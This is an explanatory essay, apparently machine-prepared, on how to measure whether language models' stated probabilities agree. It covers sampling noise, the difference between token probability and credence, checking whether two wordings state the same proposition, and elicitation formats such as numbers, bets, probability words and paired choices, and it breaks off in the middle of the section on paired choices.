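# Measuring agreement between language models' stated probabilities on identical and paraphrased propositions

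## Stated probabilities and why they are compared

When a user asks a language model how likely a claim is to be true, the model usually writes a number, such as 70%. Researchers compare the numbers from several models to learn whether the models agree. The comparison can show this only if every model answered about the same claim. Even then, the numbers vary with the exact wording, the requested form of answer, and chance. Most of the work in measuring agreement therefore goes into finding out how much of a difference comes from the models rather than from these other sources.

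### How a model comes to write a number

Language models operate on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model uses the prompt, which is the text a user sends, to estimate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of asking who directed the film *Fight Club*, where the first draw may give "David" and the second "Fincher". The model produces a percentage in the same way. If a user asks how confident it is that Fincher directed the film, the first draw may give "99" and the second "%".

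A setting called the temperature governs how even the lottery is. The model first gives each token $k$ a raw score $x_k$, and the probability of drawing that token at temperature $T$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Raising the temperature shifts probability from the highest-scoring tokens to lower-scoring ones. In an invented example, the candidate tokens for the number are "70" with a score of 2, "60" with a score of 1 and "80" with a score of 0. At temperature 1, the model outputs 70 about 67% of the time, 60 about 24% and 80 about 9%. At temperature 2, these probabilities are roughly 51%, 31% and 19%. So at temperature 1, two runs of the same prompt on the same model produce different numbers about half the time, and in about 4% of pairs one run gives 60 and the other 80.

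Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt at temperature zero, even though the software always takes the top-scoring token and researchers commonly assume that this makes a model repeatable. For the 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers traced the split to the load on the server. A server groups incoming requests into batches whose size varies with traffic, and this changes the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round when they add, a different order can change the result slightly. Once the engineers had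 fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

This source of variation probably matters little when a model answers at once with a bare percentage, which is only a token or two long, and clearly favours one of the candidate numbers. But in *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities on four small open models and found that they shift noticeably between runs when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less near 0 or 1. If "60" and "70" are about equally likely, their probabilities fall in the unstable range. A model that reasons at length before it answers also has hundreds of points at which two runs can diverge.

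Several recent models do not let users set the temperature to zero. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request with a non-default temperature, and Opus 5 reasons before answering unless the developer turns this off. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature either. Researchers comparing these models therefore have to work with sampled answers. A single sampled answer may not be typical, so they must send the same prompt many times to learn what a model tends to write. The variation among answers to the same prompt is called repeat noise.

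### The number, the token probability and the belief

Writers on this subject use "confidence" for three different things. The first is the number that the model writes as text in its reply. The second is a token probability, the weight that the model gives to a particular next token, such as "Yes". It does not appear in the reply, so a researcher has to read it from the model's output layer. The third is a belief, a state that someone attributes to the model, usually to explain its answers.

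A token's probability is not the same as a model's confidence in a claim, and no way of adding up token probabilities removes the difference. Keeling and Street consider three rules for deriving confidence from token probabilities and reject them all. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" gives 0.55 to "Yes", 0.05 to "yes" and "sure" together, 0.25 to "No", 0.10 to "probably" and 0.05 to irrelevant tokens. Counting only "Yes" puts the model's confidence at 55%, and adding the synonyms makes it 60%. Dividing that 0.60 by the total for affirmations and denials, 0.85, makes it about 71%. This last rule discards "probably", even though it expresses an attitude to the claim just as "Yes" does, and there is no obvious way to include its 10% in a single figure.

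The text before the token also matters a great deal. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the token probabilities of answers that five open models had given to four sets of questions, changing only the text before each answer. The average probability was .149 when the answer followed the plain question and .732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, a request for a guess and a probability.

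Whether written confidence or token probability is the better guide to a right answer seems to depend on how one measures. Kim and Kang compared how well each score ranks right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The written number scored .702, while the token probability scored .568 after the plain question and .757 after the original prompt. These results complicate the common verdict that written confidence is less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence, which *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites from a review by Steyvers and Peters. There is little doubt that the two quantities differ. Hu and Levy (2023), cited in *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), found that models' answers to questions about language diverge from their token probabilities, and diverge further as the prompt moves away from plain next-word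 prediction.

### Whether anything stands behind the number

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence. Keeling and Street defend three claims about attributing credences to models.

Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that scientists who call a model 75% confident generally mean it literally. Scientists attribute to models confidence in claims about much besides tokens, so the phrase isn't just shorthand for a fact about which token follows which. Keeling and Street also reject the reading that the phrase refers only to a useful figure engineers have extracted, with no suggestion that the model has any such state. They point out that developers say they want honest models. Developers distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that merely imitates a well-calibrated speaker, someone whose 80% claims come true 80% of the time. This distinction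 would be pointless if developers thought models had no confidence to report. These arguments establish what scientists mean, but scientists could still be wrong about whether models have confidence.

It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. A model's own reports are weak evidence, because training teaches it to reproduce the language of people who have beliefs. Probes are better evidence. These are small networks that researchers train to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether a statement is true. They are right more often than chance, so the internal activity carries information about truth. This does not show that the information works as a belief, or that it comes in degrees.

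The epistemic claim is that even if a model has credences, the usual methods might not detect them. A single written number is a random sample from the answers the model could give. The spread of answers over a hundred runs depends on the temperature, which the user sets. Keeling and Street think that using the temperature from training and sampling from the full distribution can fix this, but they still want an explanation of why the spread should track a credence at all. Token probabilities have the problems already described, and rewording the question also changes them.

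Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) continue the dispute in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that a model's outputs have no literal meaning because meaning requires intentions of a kind that models cannot plausibly have. They contrast a model's random selection of tokens with a person's choice of words. A person chooses among expressions for the same thought, whereas the tokens a model selects from need have no meaning in common, so the model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict its behaviour. They report that it does for highly capable models, and that written probabilities are fairly good measurements of those beliefs. Their test concerns the usefulness of attributing beliefs, whereas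 Keeling and Street were asking about mental states that cause behaviour, and that question has advanced little since.

Models can be compared without first answering this question. Someone who fully agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still observe that one model wrote 70% and another 50%, and ask why. The neutral term "stated probability" refers to the number a model writes when asked how likely a proposition is to be true. A proposition is what a sentence claims about the world, and it is defined by the conditions under which the claim would be true. A wording is the particular sentence used to put the proposition to the model.

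### Who compares the numbers

Forecasters pool several models' stated probabilities in the hope that individual errors will cancel, which happens only to the extent that the models do not all err in the same direction. Fact-checkers who consult several models about a claim can treat disagreement as a reason to investigate further. Researchers who study models' expressed opinions want to know whether two companies' products lean differently on a moral or political claim. Benchmark builders compare probabilities because two models may get equally many questions right and yet differ in how uncertain they are, as Ye and colleagues, quoted by Keeling and Street, point out.

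All of these people treat a difference between numbers as a difference between models, which can mislead them when the models were asked differently worded questions. The average of 70% and 50% is 60%, but if the two numbers are answers to different questions, 60% is not an answer to either. A fact-checker may spend an afternoon on a dispute that does not exist. An opinion researcher may report a difference between two companies that is really due to the wording of the questions.

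### A gap of twenty points

Suppose model A receives the sentence "The central bank will cut its main interest rate by the end of June" and states a probability of 70%. Model B receives "At the end of June the central bank's main interest rate will be lower than it is today" and states 50%. This difference could have four causes.

1. The sentences state different propositions. If the bank cuts the rate in April and reverses the cut in May, A's sentence is true and B's is false. Two models in perfect agreement about the economy could therefore write different numbers. For this alone to yield twenty points, though, they would have to put the chance of a cut that some rise offsets at 20%, which is a lot.
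2. There is a wording effect. Even if the researcher rules out any rise before July, so that both sentences are true in exactly the same conditions, the word "cut" may on average draw a higher number from a model than the word "lower" does.
3. There is repeat noise. Each model answered once, and the next run of the same prompt might have given 60% from both.
4. The models really disagree. On one and the same proposition, A's stated probability stays above B's when the researcher repeats the prompts and gives both models the same wordings.

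If model A writes 70% for one sentence and model B writes 50% for a paraphrase of it, these two numbers cannot show whether the difference comes from the models or the wording, because each model has answered only its own sentence, and only once. If A would write 50% for B's sentence and B would write 70% for A's, the models agree completely and the wording explains the whole difference. If each model would write the same number for either sentence, the wording explains none of it. The two numbers are consistent with both cases and with any mixture of them. Matching numbers would also be ambiguous. If both models had written 60%, one might tend to give higher probabilities but have received a sentence that lowered its answer, while the other might tend to give lower probabilities but have received a sentence that raised its answer.

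## Deciding whether two questions state the same proposition

If two models answer questions that state different propositions, they can give different probabilities even when they agree about everything, and matching probabilities can hide a disagreement. The simplest example is a pair of questions that ask about the same event but set different deadlines.

### One forecast, two deadlines

Suppose that a city is building a railway line and the work is behind schedule. Models A and B have exactly the same expectations. Each gives the line a 30% chance of opening by the end of 2027 and a 60% chance of opening by the end of 2030. A researcher asks A about 2027 and B about 2030. A writes 30%, B writes 60%, and the researcher records a gap of thirty points. If $T$ is the year in which the line opens, the gap is

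$$P(T \le 2030) - P(T \le 2027) = P(2028 \le T \le 2030) = 0.60 - 0.30 = 0.30$$

This is the chance that the line opens in 2028, 2029 or 2030. Both models assign it a probability of 30%, so they don't disagree.

Now add a more optimistic model, C.

| Model | Opens by the end of 2027 | Opens by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 85% |

If the researcher asks A about 2030 and C about 2027, both answer 60%. The numbers match even though A and C are thirty points apart on the 2027 deadline and twenty-five points apart on the 2030 deadline.

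Answers about different propositions can still reveal a disagreement if one proposition entails the other, meaning that the first cannot be true unless the second is too. A line that opens by the end of 2027 has also opened by the end of 2030, so a coherent model never gives the earlier deadline the higher probability. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this rule to test models one at a time, but it also works between models. Suppose C gives 60% for 2027 and a model D gives 40% for 2030. C must then give 2030 at least 60%, and D must give 2027 at most 40%, so they differ by at least 20 percentage points on both deadlines. This inference holds only if both models obey the rule, which a researcher would have to check. It also fails when the probability given for the earlier deadline is the lower one, as with A and B, because both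 models could then hold the same forecast.

### Identical sentences that state different propositions

Models given the same sentence may judge different propositions, because some words, such as "you", refer to different things depending on who is speaking, who is listening or when the sentence is used. Philosophers call these words indexicals.

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) that the model gave itself a 15–20% probability of being conscious under a variety of prompts, but was uncertain about where this assessment came from and whether it was valid. Suppose a researcher puts the sentence "You are conscious" to Opus 4.6 and to another company's model, and the other model answers 5%. Each model has judged a claim about itself, so both numbers could be reasonable, and each model might accept the other's. To find out whether they disagree, the researcher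 has to replace "you" with a name and ask both models about both systems. That yields four numbers, and a disagreement is a difference between the two models' numbers for the same system.

Using a model's name instead of "you" does not remove every difficulty. A model may not know which model it is. Opus 4.6 could then give different probabilities for "You are conscious" and "Claude Opus 4.6 is conscious" because of the wording alone, since the two sentences are true in the same conditions when Opus 4.6 is the listener. It may also be unclear whether the name refers to one instance, meaning the model as it runs in a single conversation, or to all instances together. When Anthropic interviewed three instances of Opus 4.6, each identified more with its own instance than with all of them together. If an instance answers about itself while the other model answers about Opus 4.6 in general, the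 two are judging different claims.

"This year" causes the same problem with time. A researcher who sends "Unemployment will rise this year" to one model on 30 December 2026 and to another on 2 January 2027 has asked about two different years. Even if both prompts are sent on the same day, "this year" may refer to different years for models trained at different times unless the prompts include the date. "Currently", "the president" and "the latest version" are ambiguous in the same way. Writing out the dates and names removes the ambiguity.

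Models can have different information even when a question's dates are fixed. A newer model's training data may include reports of layoffs that are missing from an older model's. If the two models assign different probabilities to the same claim about unemployment in 2027, they still disagree, even though the difference in training data easily explains why.

Vague words are harder to fix than indexicals. In the sentence "Unemployment will rise sharply in 2027", one model may take "sharply" to mean at least one percentage point and another at least three. A rise of at least three points is less likely than a rise of at least one, so the models would give different probabilities even if their forecasts were identical. Fact-checking labels such as "mostly true" cause the same problem when a researcher leaves them undefined.

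The term "moral patient" shows how hard it can be to tell a real disagreement from different readings of a vague word. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes moral patients as entities whose experiences or interests warrant moral consideration in their own right. In automated interviews, Opus 5 gave an average probability of 41% that it was a moral patient. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, gave 24% for itself. These probabilities are for different propositions because each is about a different model. Anthropic believes the 17-point gap arises because Opus 5 is more willing to treat moral patienthood as possible without conscious experience.

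A calculation with partly invented figures shows that this explanation could account for the whole gap. Suppose that each model gives itself a 24% chance of being conscious and takes every conscious being to be a moral patient. If Mythos 5 also holds that nothing else can be one, it writes 24%. Suppose Opus 5 thinks that, if it is not conscious, there is still a 22% chance that it is a moral patient on other grounds. Its total is then

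$$0.24 + 0.76 \times 0.22 \approx 0.41$$

The models would have the same opinion about their own consciousness and still write numbers seventeen points apart.

The two models may disagree about a moral question, or they may only be using "moral patient" differently. If Mythos 5 uses the term only for conscious beings, the models have answered different questions. If both models use it for any being that warrants moral consideration, they disagree about whether a being without conscious experience could warrant it. Anthropic's explanation fits either reading. A researcher could distinguish the two by defining the term in the prompt and then asking the moral question directly.

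Opus 5's stated probability also varied between interviews. Anthropic held three further interviews in which Opus 5 had access to internal documents, technical papers and a draft of its own system card, and it gave probabilities between 15% and 35%. Anthropic suggests that these instances may have anchored on Mythos 5's answers, which they had read. Opus 5's answers about itself differed from its earlier figure by 6 to 26 points, and the gap between the two models falls within that range.

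### Near-paraphrases

Researchers also change the proposition by accident when they reword a question. A near-paraphrase looks equivalent to the original but is true in somewhat different conditions. For example, the original might be "The line will carry its first fare-paying passengers by the end of 2027."

| What changed | Near-paraphrase | A situation in which only the original is true |
|---|---|---|
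| Deadline | The line will carry its first fare-paying passengers during 2027. | The first passengers travel in December 2026. |
| Threshold | The line will have daily passenger trains by the end of 2027. | Trains run only at weekends. |
| Scope | The whole line will be carrying fare-paying passengers by the end of 2027. | Only the northern half opens. |
| Resolution source | The transport ministry will list the line as open by the end of 2027. | The line opens in late December and the ministry updates its list in January. |

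A resolution source is the person, body or publication that settles whether a forecast came true. If two wordings name different sources, it can be that neither implies the other. For example, a rail line could open without the ministry listing it as open, or the ministry could list it as open by mistake.

How much a near-paraphrase matters depends on how likely the separating situations are. Let $P$ be the original claim and $Q$ the near-paraphrase. The probability of each is the chance that both are true plus the chance that it alone is true. When one subtracts, the shared part cancels:

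$$\Pr(P) - \Pr(Q) = \Pr(P \text{ and not } Q) - \Pr(Q \text{ and not } P)$$

If two claims have different truth conditions, a coherent model's probabilities for them can differ by at most the probability that exactly one of the claims is true. Replacing "at least 100,000 passengers" with "more than 100,000 passengers" changes whether the claim is true only if the count is exactly 100,000, so a researcher can ignore the difference. Replacing "the line" with "the whole line" may matter a great deal if the builders plan to open the line in stages, so a researcher has to know something about the railway to judge that change.

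### Two questions about the end of human work

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the October 2023 edition of a survey of AI researchers. The 2,778 participants had all published at leading AI venues. The survey has two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything, and its designers could not confidently say whether the two state the same proposition.

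The first concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second concerns "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Under both definitions, respondents should consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

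Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average curve for the 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence reached a 50% chance in 2047, while the one for the 774 answers about full automation of labor reached it in 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 editions of the survey.

The respondents as a group gave full automation of labor a much later date than high-level machine intelligence, and the definitions alone cannot explain this. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The reverse may not hold, since some tasks belong to no occupation. High-level machine intelligence therefore entails full automation of labor, or nearly does, so full automation should be at least as probable by any given year.

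Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Its answer is therefore a probability conditional on no such disruption, so the two questions state different propositions. A respondent who feared a major war, for example, could consistently give a later date for full automation. The second difference is that respondents asked about full automation had first predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates, which would be an effect of context and not of a change in the proposition.

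Grace and colleagues also allow that respondents may see the two events as less closely connected than they appear. Someone might take a "task" to be a short, well-defined piece of work and think that an occupation demands more. In that case, respondents were judging different propositions because they interpreted a vague word differently. Wording and context very likely explain some of the 69-year gap, but it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to wording.

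A second comparison in the same survey is cleaner because the event and its definition stayed the same. Grace and colleagues gave a random half of the respondents fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability that machines would reach the milestone by then. The other half got fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and were asked for the number of years. A person with settled expectations could answer both from the same curve. For example, someone who gives high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about 50%.

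The half given fixed years nevertheless put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while the half given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Fixed years had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Because the forms were assigned at random, a difference in opinion between the two groups is an unlikely explanation, and the form of the question probably caused most of the gap. A researcher who gave each form to a different profession could easily have reported that the professions disagreed by 17 years.

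### A procedure for checking equivalence

A researcher can check a pair of wordings before sending either to a model.

1. Write out the truth conditions of each wording. This means stating the event, the threshold, the scope, the first and last moments that count, and the source that will settle the matter. Names and dates replace words such as "you" and "this year", and definitions replace vague terms.
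2. Search for a situation in which one wording is true and the other false. Unusual histories are the most useful here. The event might happen early, happen only in part, happen and then be reversed, or happen without anyone reporting it.
3. Check entailment in each direction. If the first wording is true, must the second be true? If the second is true, must the first be? Someone who checks only one direction will accept a near-paraphrase that is simply a stronger or weaker claim.
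4. Ask people who did not write the wordings to confirm the result. They should work separately and try to describe a separating situation, which is more informative than a vote on whether the sentences "mean the same".

The second and third steps are in principle the same test, because one claim entails another exactly when no situation makes the first true and the second false. But nobody can imagine every situation, and checking entailment separately in each direction catches cases that a general search misses.

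The earlier example, "The line will carry its first fare-paying passengers by the end of 2027," is true if and only if at least one person who has paid a fare travels on some part of the line before midnight, local time, on 31 December 2027. A candidate paraphrase is "Before 2028 begins, at least one fare-paying passenger will have travelled on the line." Both sentences are true if the line opens early, opens only in part, or opens and then closes again. They are also true if the first train leaves at ten minutes to midnight and arrives in the new year, because the conditions count travel on any part of the line. Without those conditions, one could argue that the passengers have not "travelled on the line" until they arrive. Once both prompts include the conditions, each sentence entails the other and the pair passes.

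The sentence "The line will be open to fare-paying passengers at the end of 2027" does not pass. Suppose the line opens in October, carries its first passengers, and is then closed by a fault from December into the new year. The original would be true and the new sentence false. A line in service at the end of the year has almost certainly carried someone by then, so the new sentence is the stronger claim, and a coherent model should give it an equal or lower probability. The two sentences about the central bank's interest rate failed in the same way.

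Paleka and colleagues automated much of this work to test models on thousands of sets of related questions. They define two questions as paraphrases when one is true if and only if the other is (entailment in both directions). Each of their questions has a title, a body with detailed resolution criteria and a resolution date. They collected more than 500 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check, among other things, whether the title fitted the body and whether the criteria were clear and precise. Only 242 questions passed. This is strikingly few, since people wrote these questions for others to forecast on, although GPT-4o may have rejected some by mistake.

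After generating the related questions, Paleka and colleagues used another model call to reject sets that lacked the intended logical relation. Some sets failed because the question meant to be the opposite of the original did not have opposite resolution criteria.

Automatic checks make large tests practical, but a model that overlooks the difference between "opens by" and "is open at" when it writes a question may overlook it again when it checks one. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the main content of the related questions and to screen the original ones, and they also tested it as a forecaster. They used comments from human reviewers on their own team to improve the prompts for their filter. In a study with a few dozen pairs, people can read every one.

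The procedure does not work for mathematics. "8,633 is not a prime number" (it is 89 times 97) and "Two plus two is four" are both true in every possible situation. No situation makes one true and the other false, so the procedure would class them as paraphrases, although someone can easily be sure of one and unsure of the other. For mathematical claims a researcher needs a stricter standard, for example that both sentences attribute the same property to the same numbers and differ only in the words used for that property.

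### The objection from support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. For human judgment, this challenges the assumption made so far that a probability belongs to a proposition regardless of its wording.

The main evidence is the unpacking effect. "Died of natural causes" and "died of heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" cover the same possibilities, but people tend to judge an event more probable when its description lists some of the possibilities. A plausible explanation is that the list reminds them of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked or given too little weight.

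In the theory, each description has a degree of support, written $s$, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. The judged probability of a description $A$ against an alternative $B$ is

$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Suppose "natural causes" has a support of 3 and "unnatural causes" a support of 2, so the judged probability of a natural death is 3/5, or 60%. If unpacking natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes raises their support to 4, the judged probability rises to 4/6, about 67%. If the researcher instead unpacks only unnatural causes, into accident, homicide, suicide and others, and their support rises to 3, the judged probability of a natural death falls to 3/6, or 50%.

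Tversky and Koehler report that their experiments confirmed both shifts. They also found that people's probabilities for two complementary possibilities added up to one, as the formula requires, since $P(A, B)$ and $P(B, A)$ have the same denominator. With more than two possibilities, people's probabilities for the parts added up to more than their probability for the whole. This excess was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, such as how many deaths out of a hundred have a given cause.

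One could conclude from these results that propositions are the wrong thing to compare. If people judge descriptions, then a person who gives "natural causes" 60% and its unpacked version 67% has answered two different questions. On this view, showing that two sentences have the same truth conditions shows nothing about the judgments.

The conclusion does not follow, because the unpacking effect exists only if both descriptions refer to the same event. If the longer description had covered more deaths, a higher probability for it would have been correct, and there would have been nothing to explain. Tversky and Koehler's theory therefore depends on the distinction between a proposition and its wording, just as comparing models does.

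Bets illustrate the difference between two wordings of one proposition and two closely related propositions. Suppose someone trades at prices that match their judgments. They pay 67 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a death was due to heart disease, cancer or another natural cause, and sell for 60 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if it was due to natural causes. The tickets pay out in exactly the same cases, so this person loses 7 cents whatever the cause of death. Suppose they also pay 70 cents for a ticket on "The central bank will cut its main interest rate by the end of June" and sell for 50 cents a ticket on "At the end of June the rate will be lower than it is today." They lose 20 cents on this trade unless the bank cuts the rate and reverses the cut before the end of June, in which case they gain 80 cents. The trade could be sensible if a reversal is likely enough.

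Support theory shows that a person may have no single probability for a proposition, only a probability for each way of describing it. The same may be true of a model, which experiments can test. A researcher who uses only one wording learns how two models judge that description. The models might differ by ten percentage points when the prompt mentions natural causes and not at all when it lists heart disease and cancer. To compare their judgments of the event itself, the researcher must test both models on each of several wordings that pass the equivalence check.

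## Eliciting a probability from each model

Once two wordings have passed the equivalence check, a researcher must choose an answer format. The researcher can have the model give a percentage, pick a word such as "unlikely", accept or decline a bet, or choose the more likely of two claims. These formats measure different things, so every model in a comparison needs the same one. Otherwise, a difference in format can be mistaken for a difference in opinion, as the survey of AI researchers illustrated.

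The last column of the table concerns closed models. Customers can send prompts to a closed model but cannot inspect its network.

| Answer format | What it measures | Cost for one claim | Works on closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | The stated probability | One call | Yes |
| Token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | How strongly the model favours one next word over the other | One short call | Only if the company releases token probabilities |
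| Share of "Yes" over repeated samples | How often the model answers "Yes" | Dozens of calls or more | Yes |
| Probability word | Which phrase the model picks | One call, plus a conversion into numbers | Yes |
| Bets | Whether the probability lies above a threshold | One call for each set of odds | Yes |
| Choices between two claims | The order in which the model ranks claims | Several calls for each pair | Yes |
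| Several estimates at once | A set of numbers and their average | One longer call | Yes |

### A written number, or "Yes" and "No"

A written number is the simplest format that works with every model, but the prompt has to define the scale. In early trials for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, some models treated higher numbers as less likely, so the researchers added the meanings of 0, 50 and 100 to the prompt. Jhang (2026) found in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that scales with a smaller range made models less likely to repeat a percentage from the question, but increased their error on problems with a calculable answer. A scale from 0 to 100 is therefore a sensible default.

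To use token probabilities, the researcher asks for a "Yes" or "No" answer on whether the claim is true, then divides the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of the two words. One call is enough because the result doesn't depend on which word is sampled. Besides the problem of synonyms described earlier, this format has two weaknesses for comparing models. First, models can favour particular answer symbols regardless of content, such as "A" in a multiple-choice question, and this bias may differ between models. Second, a model that reasons before answering is likely to give "Yes" a probability close to 1 once it has written "so the line will probably open on time", whether it would have stated 60% or 95%.

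Sampling a model's answer repeatedly and calculating the share of "Yes" requires no access to the model's internals. If the model answers immediately at temperature 1, this share slowly approaches the token probability of "Yes" as the number of calls grows. If that probability is 70%, the standard error after 100 calls is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100}$, or about 4.6 percentage points.

A more serious objection is that a model may say "Yes" whenever its confidence passes some threshold. A model that is 60% confident and one that is 95% confident could then both answer "Yes" all 100 times. Smolin and Wilder found that the choices of strong models come close to following such a rule. For these models, a share of "Yes" answers near 0% or 100% shows only whether their confidence is below or above the threshold.

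### Why a likely sentence is not a likely truth

A language model also assigns a probability to any sentence as a piece of text. If the sentence consists of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, its likelihood is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it:

$$P(\text{sentence}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A sentence's likelihood is the chance that the model would produce exactly those words in that order. It is easy to compute with open models, but it is not the probability that the sentence is true, because the likelihoods of a claim and its opposite do not add up to one. For example, "The line will open by 2027" might have a likelihood of one in a million and "The line will not open by 2027" one in two million, with nearly all the remaining probability going to other texts. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives 67%, but that figure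 partly reflects which sentence people tend to write. People often write false sentences to mock or correct them, and seldom write truths that everyone takes for granted.

The likelihood a model assigns to a proposition also changes with the wording. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, some on English documents and others on a Spanish translation of the same documents. They gave the models multiple-choice science questions and counted the option with the highest likelihood as each model's answer. At the smallest size, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3%. When the models had to write the answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%, so the gap came from the scoring method. Replacing only the correct options with their highest-likelihood paraphrases raised accuracy by about 8 points.

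Averaging the negative log-probability over tokens does not make scores comparable between models that divide text differently. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) examines this average and its exponential, perplexity. Suppose two models give a sentence the same probability, $e^{-12}$, but one splits it into six tokens and the other into eight. The averages are 2 and 1.5, and the perplexities are about 7.4 and 4.5. The sentence looks much more probable under the second model, even though both models gave it the same probability.

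A model can misunderstand which probability it is being asked to estimate. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports a trial in which gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, was asked what probability "almost certain" expresses and answered 1 out of 100. Its explanation was about how rarely the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing.

### Probability words

Models often give users words such as "likely" instead of percentages, so words are a natural format to study. But two models may use the same word for different probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tests 19 models on eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The researchers asked each model ten times what number each expression stood for and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people.

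The models ranked the words as people do, and they agreed almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They disagreed most about "possible", which averaged about 51 across models and about 37 among people. Some people place this word near zero and others near 50. If one model uses "possible" for 35% and another for 55%, both can give the same answer while their probabilities differ by 20 points.

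The study also measured how much information models lose when they convert a number to words and back. The researchers gave a model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate call what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number, Claude Opus 4.5's within 6.6, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's within 15. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. A conversion error of 15 points would be much larger than most of the differences a researcher hopes to detect.

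Belem and colleagues, cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, found that models attach a higher number to the same probability word when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. A conversion table built from isolated words may therefore be wrong when those words describe a particular claim. Collecting words is useful for studying what users will read, but asking for the number directly is better for comparing probabilities.

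### Bets

A bet turns a probability into a decision. Suppose a model gains $r$ points if a claim is true and loses one point if it is false. Accepting has a positive expected value when

$$rp - (1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

If a model maximises expected points and accepts a bet at a gain of 4 points but declines it at a gain of 2, its probability lies between 20% and 33.3%. Each answer gives only one bound, so finding a narrow range takes many calls.

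Smolin and Wilder checked the proviso by presenting the same decision in three ways. One prompt offered a bet, another told the model to act if the probability was at least a given threshold, and a third stated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. An agent that maximises expected value would switch at the same probability in all three. Weaker models did not, and they often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. These differences largely disappeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined closely. A weaker model might decline a favourable bet out of caution about risk, so when weaker models bet differently, one cannot conclude that they assign different probabilities.

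### Choices between two claims

A researcher can avoid numbers by asking a model which of two claims is more likely to be true. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, used this format to find out what four models already believed before testing how they analysed data. The medical claims were that alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination and an unnamed "Exposure X" each increase the risk of pharyngeal cancer. Yang wrote similar sets of three claims about election fraud and military conflicts.

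Yang formed three pairs from three claims and showed each pair in both orders, with nine versions of the question and three phrasings of the claims. This makes $3 \times 2 \times 9 \times 3 = 162$ comparisons for each model and subject. The questions included which claim was more plausible, which deserved higher credence, and which the model would bet on.

Yang then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of paired contests into a ranking. Each claim $j$ receives a strength $\theta_j$, and the chance that the model picks $j$ over $k$ is

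$$\Pr(j \text{ over } k) = \frac{e^{\theta_j}}{e^{\theta_j} + e^{\theta_k}}$$

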